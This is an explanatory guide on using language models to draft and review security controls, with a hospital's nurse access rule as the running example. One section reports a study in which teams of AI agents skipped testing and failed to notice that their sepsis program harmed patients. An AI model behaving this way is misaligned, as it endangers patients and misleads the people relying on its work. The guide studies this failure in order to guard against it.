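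Analysis tools can also have faults. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs in Cedar's validator while proving that it worked, and automated testing with millions of random inputs found 21 more across Cedar. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) warns that small mistakes in translating policies into formulas can silently invalidate an analysis and are hard to find by testing alone. SymCert therefore helps developers prove that the analysis itself is correct.

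Analyzing the nurse rule cannot show whether the hospital's data is correct. If the roster still lists Ben as the nurse for a patient who left his ward in June, even a rule that has been proved correct will let him read that patient's record in December. The proof also doesn't show that anyone has installed the rule.

Much of a compliance programme cannot be written as a formula. Software can confirm that every nurse completed the annual privacy course, but not that a nurse would recognise a fraudulent phone call. Software can check part of incident response. SOCpilot has rules for which actions a plan must include, which must not come too early and which need approval. A program can therefore check that a plan includes approval for disconnecting a server, but not whether the manager who has to approve it will be reachable at night.

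## Can a second language model do the reviewing?

A second language model can find many of the faults in a drafted control, but it tends to miss the same faults as the first model and to accept reassuring statements without checking them. It can also read text that no solver can handle, such as a policy on staff training, and it is cheap. In one of the studies below, checking policies against a whole framework cost about $85 for each of two organisations.

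### Judging policies against a framework

In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) tested how well models judge whether existing policies cover 1,007 controls in SP 800-53. They used the real policies of two organisations, about 80,000 words each. Their system, PACE, splits the policies into short passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each control. A model then labels the control "fully covered", "partially covered" or "not covered". If coverage is incomplete, the model lists what is missing in a separate step.

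Two security researchers created the answer key by independently labelling every control for both organisations and then resolving their differences. They labelled unclear cases "partially covered". Before they resolved their differences, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other. Most of their disagreements were about whether coverage was full or partial.

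The partial label matters because many policies mention the right subject but leave out details. A policy might require periodic access reviews without saying who performs them or how often. With only two labels, a reviewer would have to call the control covered, which hides the gap, or uncovered, which ignores a useful sentence. At the first organisation, the researchers labelled 42% of the controls partially covered and only 11% fully covered. At the second, the figures were 43% and 13%.

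Saha and Shukla report their results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At the first organisation, 110 controls were fully covered. Suppose a model labels 120 controls as fully covered and is right about 100 of them. Its precision is 83%, its recall is 91% and its F1 is 87%. The 20 wrong labels give false assurance, but F1 weights each one the same as each of the 10 covered controls the model missed. A hospital should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

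The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 88.54% at the first organisation and 82.31% at the second. The procedure made a large difference. Without retrieval, the same model scored 50.52% at the first organisation. With retrieval, but producing the label, the gaps and the recommendations in a single step, it scored 64.91%.

Voicu suggested judging a model against the level of agreement among experts, and these results allow a rough comparison. If Claude used each of the three labels about as often as the experts did, its accuracy implies a kappa of about 0.84 at the first organisation and 0.75 at the second. Both are slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other. But Claude's labels were compared with the settled answers, which each expert had helped to write, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was better than either expert.

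Models that ran on the researchers' own computers did much worse. The best of them at the first organisation, Qwen2.5 7B, had an F1 of 48.65% and an accuracy of 51.9%, compared with 47.3% accuracy for labelling every control "not covered". Results also varied between organisations. Mistral 7B scored 47.06% at the first and 66.58% at the second, so a company can't assume that a model tested elsewhere will work as well on its own policies.

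PACE reads only policies, so even a correct "fully covered" label doesn't show that a control operates. The hospital's nurse policy could receive that label even if every nurse can open every record.

### Small models as auditors

*ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models that run on an ordinary processor, because some organisations do not want to send their policies to an outside company and many cannot afford specialised hardware. Each model acted as an auditor and decided whether a set of policies conformed to each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002. Certified auditors supplied three real sets of policies with their own verdicts.

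The auditors had found that one set conformed on all 93 controls, another on 55 and the third on 21. A model that approved everything would have agreed with the auditors 61% of the time. Negi and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, on which approving everything scores 50%. It averages the share of conforming controls that a model approves and the share of non-conforming controls that it rejects.

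The best model, Granite 4.1 8B, had a balanced accuracy of 75.0% and a kappa of 0.528. Four of the eight models scored below 60%, including Phi-4, the largest. Phi-4 had scored highest of these models in an earlier test of recall of guidance on the same 93 controls, so knowing a standard is evidently different from noticing that a policy fails to meet it.

Some models also mistook the requirement for the policy. The prompt contained both, and one model reported that the policy covered data masking (hiding sensitive values) when only the ISO text mentioned it. The models' confidence scores did not help find such errors. In the examples the researchers examined, the scores mostly followed the verdict, with 90 or 95 for "conforms" and 30 for "does not conform". These results are weak evidence about the strongest current models, but they are a warning to a small company that plans to run its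 reviewer on an office computer.

### Reassurance and warning

A reviewing model often receives other material with the draft, such as a scanner's report or the drafter's explanation of why the control is sound. *Trusting the Tool* tested what happens when such material is wrong. Eleven model configurations from four vendors looked for security flaws in pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known flaw and the other with that flaw repaired. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The researchers built the analyser so that they could replace true notes with false ones about the same lines.

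Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when it received true notes, but 64% when the notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present. In a later test of seven more models, four dropped by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms, in which the notes wrongly described the repaired function as lacking a check, never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised the share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared from 67% to 79%.

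The difference seems to arise because a false alarm about a missing check prompts the model to look at the line in question, where it finds the check, while a false assurance that a check is present doesn't prompt it to look. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When it had to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances, so it could usually spot both.

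Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as "claims to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions the researchers had used to choose that wording. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note made no difference.

Verifying each claim in a separate step, then showing the reviewer which claims had failed, worked better. On unseen functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. Another model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

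The study used short pieces of code, so applying its findings to compliance documents is an inference. But those documents consist largely of assurances. If a draft states that "the records system restricts nurses to assigned patients", a reviewing model may accept the claim and check other parts of the draft instead.

### When two models miss the same fault

Suppose a hospital's controls could contain 1,000 faults, and the drafting model leaves 100 of them in the text. A reviewing model also misses 10% of faults overall. If its misses are independent of the drafter's, it overlooks 10 of the 100, so 1% of the possible faults remain. If the two models tend to miss the same faults, and the reviewer overlooks half of the 100, 50 remain, or 5%.

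The reviewer's overall miss rate could be 10% in both cases. It might miss 50 of the drafter's 100 faults and 50 of the other 900. A test on a general collection of faults would then show a miss rate of 10%, even though the reviewer misses 50% of the drafter's faults, which are the ones that matter.

Researchers usually describe this overlap as a correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. If both models miss a share *m* of faults and the correlation is ρ, the share that survives is:

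m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Two recent studies provide values for ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of short sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. The table applies the correlations from both studies to two models that each miss 10% of faults.

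| Pair of models | Correlation | Drafter's faults that the reviewer misses | Faults that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Average pair in Kohli's study | 0.39 | 45% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, average pair | 0.56 | 60% | 6.0% |

The last row shows that buying the reviewer from another vendor doesn't make its errors independent. The three models in that row come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies.

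Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By a rough calculation from the study's averages, a small model would miss about 43% of a leading model's errors, and a leading model from another company would miss about 48%. The small model would also wrongly dispute about 29% of all answers, compared with 6% for the other company's model, and somebody would have to sort through those objections.

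Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. With *k* models and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that they are worth is roughly:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For Kohli's nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case on average. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed on many questions, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings.

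A test of legal knowledge is closer to compliance work. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct answers were often outvoted.

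Models that review code for security also miss some of the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into widely used software such as Firefox. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. All eight missed the same 23, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

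A reviewer model can add little if it is similar to the first model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 63 vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, found 56% of the full set but only four of those 63 (6%). Models from different companies added more, and the three best together found about 90%. To benefit from that, a person would have to read every report and recognise the correct one.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but described the wrong fault. A compliance officer could fix the problem described in a comment on a faulty paragraph and leave the real fault in place.

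None of these studies measured how often one model misses the faults in another's draft. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which reviews research on AI code review, found no study that directly tested a writing model followed by a reviewing model with no outside check. The figures in the table are therefore estimates of what could happen with security controls, and the real overlap may be higher or lower.

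### Teams of agents

A company can also give the whole job to a team of AI agents, with separate agents to draft the policy, write the code and review both. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with this data, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points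 for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent or from the team's results on a different task.

In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

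Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other and reviews by the manager, and also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Appointing the lead without the specification was less reliable. All the models tested were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

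A team of agents building the nurse rule could fail in the same way. One agent writes an accurate policy, another writes valid Cedar code, and a third connects the roster. A reviewer approves each piece. The rule may still let in a nurse from another ward if no agent is assigned to test that request on the finished system.

### When a model reviewer adds information

A reviewer is more useful if it has evidence that the drafter lacked. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a study of the security company Snyk's own product, a static analyser found 16 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 5 missed, and Claude found 12 that the analyser missed. The analyser did well on known patterns but found none of three flaws that let users reach or change data they shouldn't. Claude found two or three of these, depending on its settings. The nurse rule has this kind of flaw.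 For a hospital policy, the extra evidence could be an export of the live permissions or a log of who opened which records.

Giving the reviewer a different task can also help. Asking "Does this policy satisfy AC-3?" encourages the model to accept the draft's claims. The hospital could instead give a model the requirement without the draft, ask it to list the requests the system must refuse, and compare that list with the policy. It could also ask the model to quote the policy sentence that meets each part of the requirement, then check the quotations in a separate step. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

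Finally, the hospital needs to know how often its reviewer misses the drafter's faults. It can collect faults that people have found in the drafting model's earlier work, put them back into otherwise sound policies and count how many the reviewer finds. It should also include some sound policies to count false alarms. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the reviewer misses three of 30 faults, its true miss rate on such faults could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The test will also leave out faults that nobody has noticed, which may be the ones that both models miss.

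## How should people review a drafted control and release it into production?

A reviewer should decide what a control must do before reading the model's draft, and should read every high-impact control in full. The organisation should then release the control in stages and try to break it on the live system. Experiments support deciding before reading the draft, although they tested online workers on unrelated tasks. The argument for staged release comes mainly from engineering practice.

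### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on people working with an AI.

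The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them deliberately wrong. In some rounds, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Some rounds had no AI.

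| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). Their effect on how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestions was fairly small (d = 0.36). People who had no AI still did much better on those questions, so the forcing steps removed only part of the harm from wrong suggestions.

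The forcing steps made almost no difference to accuracy overall. By a rough calculation from the averages, they lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, which cancelled out the gain on questions where it was wrong. A hospital might still use them for its access rules, because losing an hour to questioning a good rule is less serious than approving a bad one that can expose every record.

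The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. But when reviewing a control, deciding first gives the reviewer something to compare with the draft. Before opening the model's version of the nurse rule, a reviewer could write down who must get in, whom the system must refuse, when access ends and who may override the rule. A reviewer who has written "a nurse from another ward" will then look for the line of code that keeps that nurse out.

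People rated the system as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 out of 5) than without one (2.64). The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking completed the full task correctly, including choosing the best replacement, 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without one. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

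Later results are mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with a model's help. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to the summary, added friction can make people rely on a model less without making them better at telling good advice from bad, and warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias.

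These results are a reason to avoid steps that only slow the reviewer down, such as an "Are you sure?" pop-up, which gives the reviewer nothing to check the draft against.

### Making a draft cheap to check

Many tools show an explanation next to the model's answer, but several experiments found that this didn't reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task itself, which would make it sensible to skip them.

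They tested this with mazes. An AI suggested which exit each maze led to, and was wrong on six of 30 mazes in the main version of the experiment. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On medium ones (25 by 25), any difference was small enough to be due to chance. On large ones (50 by 50), it clearly reduced over-reliance (estimated effect 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, 95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). A highlighted route is quick to check even in a large maze, which takes a long time to solve.

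In another experiment, the researchers replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. Both formats contained the same information, but following written directions through a maze is tedious. In a further experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

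When a model writes a paragraph explaining why a policy satisfies AC-3, the reviewer still has to find the clause and compare it with the policy line by line. The comparison is easier if each sentence of the policy appears beside the exact words of the clause it is meant to meet. An ordinary program should copy those words from the official document so that the model cannot misquote them. A link to the front page of a catalogue several hundred pages long saves the reviewer very little work.

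Some direct evidence supports showing sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another large experiment, in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from a language model. Source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. In code review, 89% of the developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. One described going to the line of code a comment pointed to and reaching an independent conclusion.

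Highlighting doesn't always help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and online workers wrong AI suggestions about teaching decisions, and highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. People can easily see that a highlighted route through a wall is wrong, but they have to judge whether a highlighted sentence supports the draft. Checking a draft against its source text also reveals only errors in what the draft says, so the reviewer still has to start from the clause to find omissions.

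### Would experts do better than online workers?

Most of these participants were unfamiliar with the task and earned only a few dollars, so they had little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine that did used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

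Compliance staff may therefore need less help than Buçinca and colleagues' participants did. But in *AI Knows Best?*, expertise did not fully protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI suggested a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. Both groups did better on those questions when they saw no suggestion.

### Planted errors and a separate approver

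Planting known errors in drafts can test human reviewers as well as models. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record which ones screeners notice. This method is more informative than counting approvals, because a reviewer who approves everything has the same approval rate as a careful reviewer who receives only good drafts.

Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors in a batch of policies. Its reviewer finds 15 of them, or 75%, and also finds six real errors. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the six are also about 75% of the total:

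estimated real errors = 6 / 0.75 = 8

About two real errors probably remain in the batch. This estimate is rough because a reviewer who finds 15 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would leave between one and six real errors. The estimate is also too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. A missing sentence about when access ends is a better test than a misspelled clause number, which is easy to plant and find.

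Planting errors takes an expert's time and can annoy reviewers, who may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. A planted error left in the policies is also dangerous, so the hospital should keep a list of every one and remove them all before anyone can install or publish the policies. The method's arithmetic is sound, but none of the experiments described above tested the method on people reviewing controls.

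It is also standard advice to have someone other than the drafter approve the control. AC-5, the separation of duties control in SP 800-53, is mainly meant to stop one person from abusing their position. A second person can also catch honest mistakes, because an employee who prompted the model is likely to see what they meant to ask for instead of what the draft contains.

However, the second person has to actually review the change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most AI-assisted code changes were closed without an explicit review. Changes from developers with little ownership of the code were even approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. An organisation can set its software to block any change that lacks a second person's approval, but the software cannot verify that the person read the change.

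*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes advice to add interface features such as an extra click or a statement of the model's limits. These cost less than a second reviewer, but the results on disclaimers and friction suggest that they will achieve less.

### What happens when the drafts outnumber the reviewers

Careful review takes time, and models increase the number of drafts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The company reached the goal after ten months.

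The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
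| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments, but the pattern suggests that people had a limited capacity for detailed review and dealt with the extra work by approving it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in a wider sample of public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for those without it. AI authorship alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, although some of the second group may contain unlabelled AI code.

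He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and even fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss defects and incidents.

Reverts are an especially weak measure of missed security faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it. If a change locks nurses out of the records system, the ward will complain within minutes and an engineer will revert it. But nobody complains about a change that lets every nurse read every record, because nothing stops working. When somebody finds such a fault, perhaps a year later, an engineer will probably write a new fix instead of reverting a change that other work now depends on. The share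 of reverts can also fall simply because the number of other changes has grown.

Compliance teams can apply a recommendation from He and colleagues, which is to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to keep track of what people no longer review. A team that decides draft by draft will probably skip reviewing the longest drafts when it is busy.

### How many controls to check

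A team with too little time to read everything can check a random sample, as auditors do. If a share *p* of the controls is wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong control is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of controls that are wrong | Chance that 30 include at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
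| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

The table assumes a large batch, and small ones need somewhat fewer checks. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong control in the sample. Recognising only half of them has the same effect as halving the error rate. With 5% of the controls wrong, that reviewer's chance of finding an error in a sample of 30 falls from 79% to 53%, and a 95% chance requires 119 controls instead of 59. This is one reason to test reviewers on planted errors before choosing a sample size.

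Suppose a model drafts 1,000 controls for the hospital, roughly the number in SP 800-53, and 50 of them are wrong. A random sample of 30 will contain one or two of the wrong controls on average. A reviewer who corrects those and approves the batch leaves about 48 wrong controls in place. Errors in the sample are a sign that the batch has a problem, so the reviewer should check other controls of the same kind, such as everything the model drafted from the same new regulation.

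Even if all 30 controls in a sample are correct, up to 9.5% of the whole batch, or 95 of 1,000 controls, could still plausibly be wrong.

Sampling also ignores how much damage each error would do. The nurse rule has only a 3% chance of being among the 30, yet an error in it could expose every patient's record. A hospital should fully review any control whose failure could expose many records, give somebody an administrator's powers or keep staff from treating a patient. It should choose these controls by their consequences rather than by the model's stated confidence, which Mariyanayagam's tests showed to be a poor guide.

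If 80 of the 1,000 controls are in this group and each takes half an hour, reviewing them takes 40 hours. Reviewing a sample of 59 from the rest takes about 30 more hours. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 500 hours, and the time pressure would probably lead to silent approvals like those He and colleagues observed.

### A survey that links skipped checks to fines

In a 2026 survey, 37% of compliance teams that never check what AI tells them about regulations reported a fine from a regulator, compared with 13% of teams that do check. Enhesa, which sponsored the survey, sells regulatory information and so benefits if customers distrust unchecked AI. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that the 273 respondents were senior decision makers in compliance, risk, law, sustainability, and environment, health and safety at multinational companies with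 at least 5,000 employees.

In a survey covered by Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (2026), two fifths of respondents said their teams always or often act on AI guidance without an expert's review. The most common reasons were pressure for speed (47%), trust in the tool's accuracy (42%) and urgent deadlines (34%). More than half (56%) reported at least one bad outcome from AI output that was wrong or unchecked; 30% reported incorrect filings and 18% reported failed audits.

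The survey shows only a correlation, despite EHS Today's headline, and another of its results suggests that the gap may exaggerate the benefit of checking. Among teams that had put sensitive material into personal AI tools, 82% reported a bad outcome, compared with 9% of teams that had not. Pasting a confidential document into a personal chatbot doesn't make a filing incorrect, so it is more likely that generally careless teams skip checks, misuse tools and get fined for several reasons. Heavily regulated companies may also face more fines and more deadlines.

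The survey could also understate the gap, since a team that was fined may have started checking afterwards. It covered regulatory guidance in general, not security controls. The results give teams a reasonable argument for finding out how often they skip review, but are a poor basis for predicting how many fines review would prevent.

Organisations may not know how they should review and release a drafted control. Klokner (2026) reports in *AI in the Audit Room* that most have a policy on AI use but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal audit often finds errors only after they have reached the board, a regulator or the public.

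### Taking the nurse rule through release

Suppose a model has drafted the nurse rule for a hospital whose current system lets every nurse open every record. The rule has passed the automated checks, and perhaps a second model has commented on it. The table lists the further checks it should pass.

| Gate | Error it catches | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner and source clause | A false citation or an invented requirement | Experiments on showing sources, in other tasks | Minutes per control |
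| Independent review | A missing condition or a poor fit with ward practice | Experiments on deciding first, mostly with online workers | Experts' time |
| Log-only trial | A rule that would lock out staff who need access | Engineering practice | The old rule stays in force for weeks |
| Limited rollout | Problems that appear only when refusals are real | Engineering practice | Running two rules at once |
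| Attempts to break the rule | Access that the live system should refuse | Each attempt shows directly what the system does | A tester's time and test accounts |
| Rollback | None, but it shortens a lockout | Engineering practice | Rehearsals, and a return to the old weaknesses |
| Monitoring | A rule or roster that stops working later | Engineering practice | Staff to answer the alerts |
| Re-review after changes | A rule that no longer fits the standard or system | Reasoning from how controls go out of date | Repeated work |

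### Before the rule refuses anyone

The rule's owner should be someone with the authority to decide what it ought to do, such as the deputy director of nursing. An engineer who maintains the code doesn't have the authority to decide whether a nurse keeps access after a patient changes ward. The entry for the rule should cite NIST controls AC-3 and AC-6, quote the relevant words, and separate what NIST requires from what the hospital chose. If the model has added a 90-day review "as required by NIST", the owner will then see that the quoted text doesn't mention 90 days.

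For the independent review, a ward manager and an engineer who did not prompt the model each list the requests the system must refuse, and only then open the draft. The ward manager is likely to think of nurses who have moved, agency staff and relatives. The engineer can check whether the code has a condition for each. Both should record what they compared.

In a log-only trial, each time a nurse opens a record, the system follows the old rule and logs what the new one would have decided. SELinux, an access control system for Linux, has a "permissive" mode that works this way.

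Suppose that during the trial nurses open 6,000 records a day, and the correct rule would have refused 240 of those requests. The ward managers look into a sample and find that most came from agency nurses whom nobody had entered on the roster. The hospital can now fix the roster before it enforces the rule, instead of locking those nurses out on the first morning. Some of the remaining requests might have come from nurses who had no good reason to open the record, which is what the rule is supposed to stop.

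The faulty version of the rule lets every nurse read every record, as the old system does, so the log would show no disagreements between the two in all 6,000 requests. A team looking only for lockouts would take this as a perfect result and release the rule. If a new restriction would have refused no nurse in a month, somebody should find out why before going further.

The trial should last long enough to cover a full roster cycle, including a weekend and a change of rotation. During that time, patients' records remain as exposed as before. If the hospital already has evidence that staff are misusing their access, it may have to shorten the trial and accept more disruption.

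### One ward first

The hospital then enforces the rule on one ward, which reveals some problems that a log-only trial would miss. The log might have counted a refused request as a single event, but a nurse who is actually refused will try again, phone the help desk or borrow a colleague's login, and borrowed logins are themselves a security problem.

The sampling formula also helps to decide how long to wait. If a fault affects one request in 1,000 and the ward's nurses open 300 records a day, the chance of seeing it at least once in a week is:

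1 − 0.999^2,100 ≈ 88%

This holds only if the fault can occur on that ward. The quietest ward is the easiest place to start but has the fewest transfers, emergencies and agency nurses. A busier ward gives the hospital more information, as long as staff have a working emergency override and someone to call.

Before the rule is rolled out more widely, a tester should try to get around it on the live system. The hospital creates a fictitious patient record and a test account for a nurse on another ward, and the tester uses that account to try to open the record. This test can expose the missing condition, or show that nobody loaded the rule or that another policy overrides it.

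The tester should also try less obvious routes, such as the phone app, the search page, a printed summary and the copy of the database that analysts use. The tester can then try the account of a nurse who left the ward yesterday, or a clerk's account that someone has added to the list of assigned nurses. The security team should know about the tests in advance so that it doesn't raise a false alarm and can check whether the attempts appear in its logs.

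One successful attempt to do what a control forbids proves that the control has a fault, but ten refusals are much weaker evidence that it works, because another route might succeed. Formal analysis can cover every request that reaches the rule, but only testing with real attempts can show that a request never reaches it.

### When something goes wrong

Engineers should keep the previous version of a control ready for rollback, name the people who may restore it outside working hours, and practise restoring it. If the new rule stops a whole ward's staff from seeing their patients' records, restoring the old one is probably right.

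But the old version of this rule gives every nurse access to every record, so rolling back after a lockout removes the protection completely, and the hospital may forget to put it back once the immediate problem is solved. Whoever restores the old version should have to set a time limit for it. When the problem affects only a few nurses, the hospital should first try the emergency override, which does less damage because it opens one record at a time.

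Rolling back also won't fix a leak if the previous version leaked just as much. If the tester finds that unassigned nurses can still get in, the engineers have to correct the new rule. They should then repeat the review and the attempts to break the rule, because a hurried correction can introduce another fault.

### After release

A control that works at release can stop working later. The simplest monitor repeats the tester's main attempt automatically. Every morning, a program logs in as the unassigned test nurse, tries to open the invented patient's record and raises an alarm if the record opens. It also checks that an assigned test nurse can open the record, because a system that refuses everyone would otherwise pass.

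These checks would not detect an outdated roster, because they use invented patients whose assignments never change. The hospital also needs to compare the roster with another source, such as the staff schedule. Each month, a ward manager could take a random sample of records that nurses opened and check whether each nurse was caring for that patient. The sampling table applies here too, so a sample of 30 records is enough to find a common problem but will usually not include a rare one.

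The hospital should also track the number of refusals and overrides. A sudden jump in refusals suggests that the roster feed has broken, and a fall to zero may mean that somebody has switched the rule off. If staff use the emergency override 40 times a night, either the rule doesn't fit how the ward works or people have learned to click through it. The hospital should start with a few alerts that somebody will answer, since staff who receive hundreds soon stop reading them.

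Some changes should trigger a new review even when no monitor has raised an alert. A new version of the drafting model does not alter installed rules, but using it to regenerate the policy should trigger a review because the new text may omit a condition that the old text contained. The hospital's figures on how often reviewers catch the model's errors may also no longer apply, since the new model may make different errors. The team should compare the new draft with the approved version and plant a new set of errors to measure again how many reviewers catch.

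When NIST revises SP 800-53, the hospital can use the source clause recorded for each control to list the controls that cite a changed entry, instead of rereading all 1,000. Changes to the hospital's own systems are harder to track because another team often makes them. A supplier might rename the roster field, or an engineer might launch a phone app that reads records without applying the rule. Whoever approves such a change should first run the morning test through the new route.
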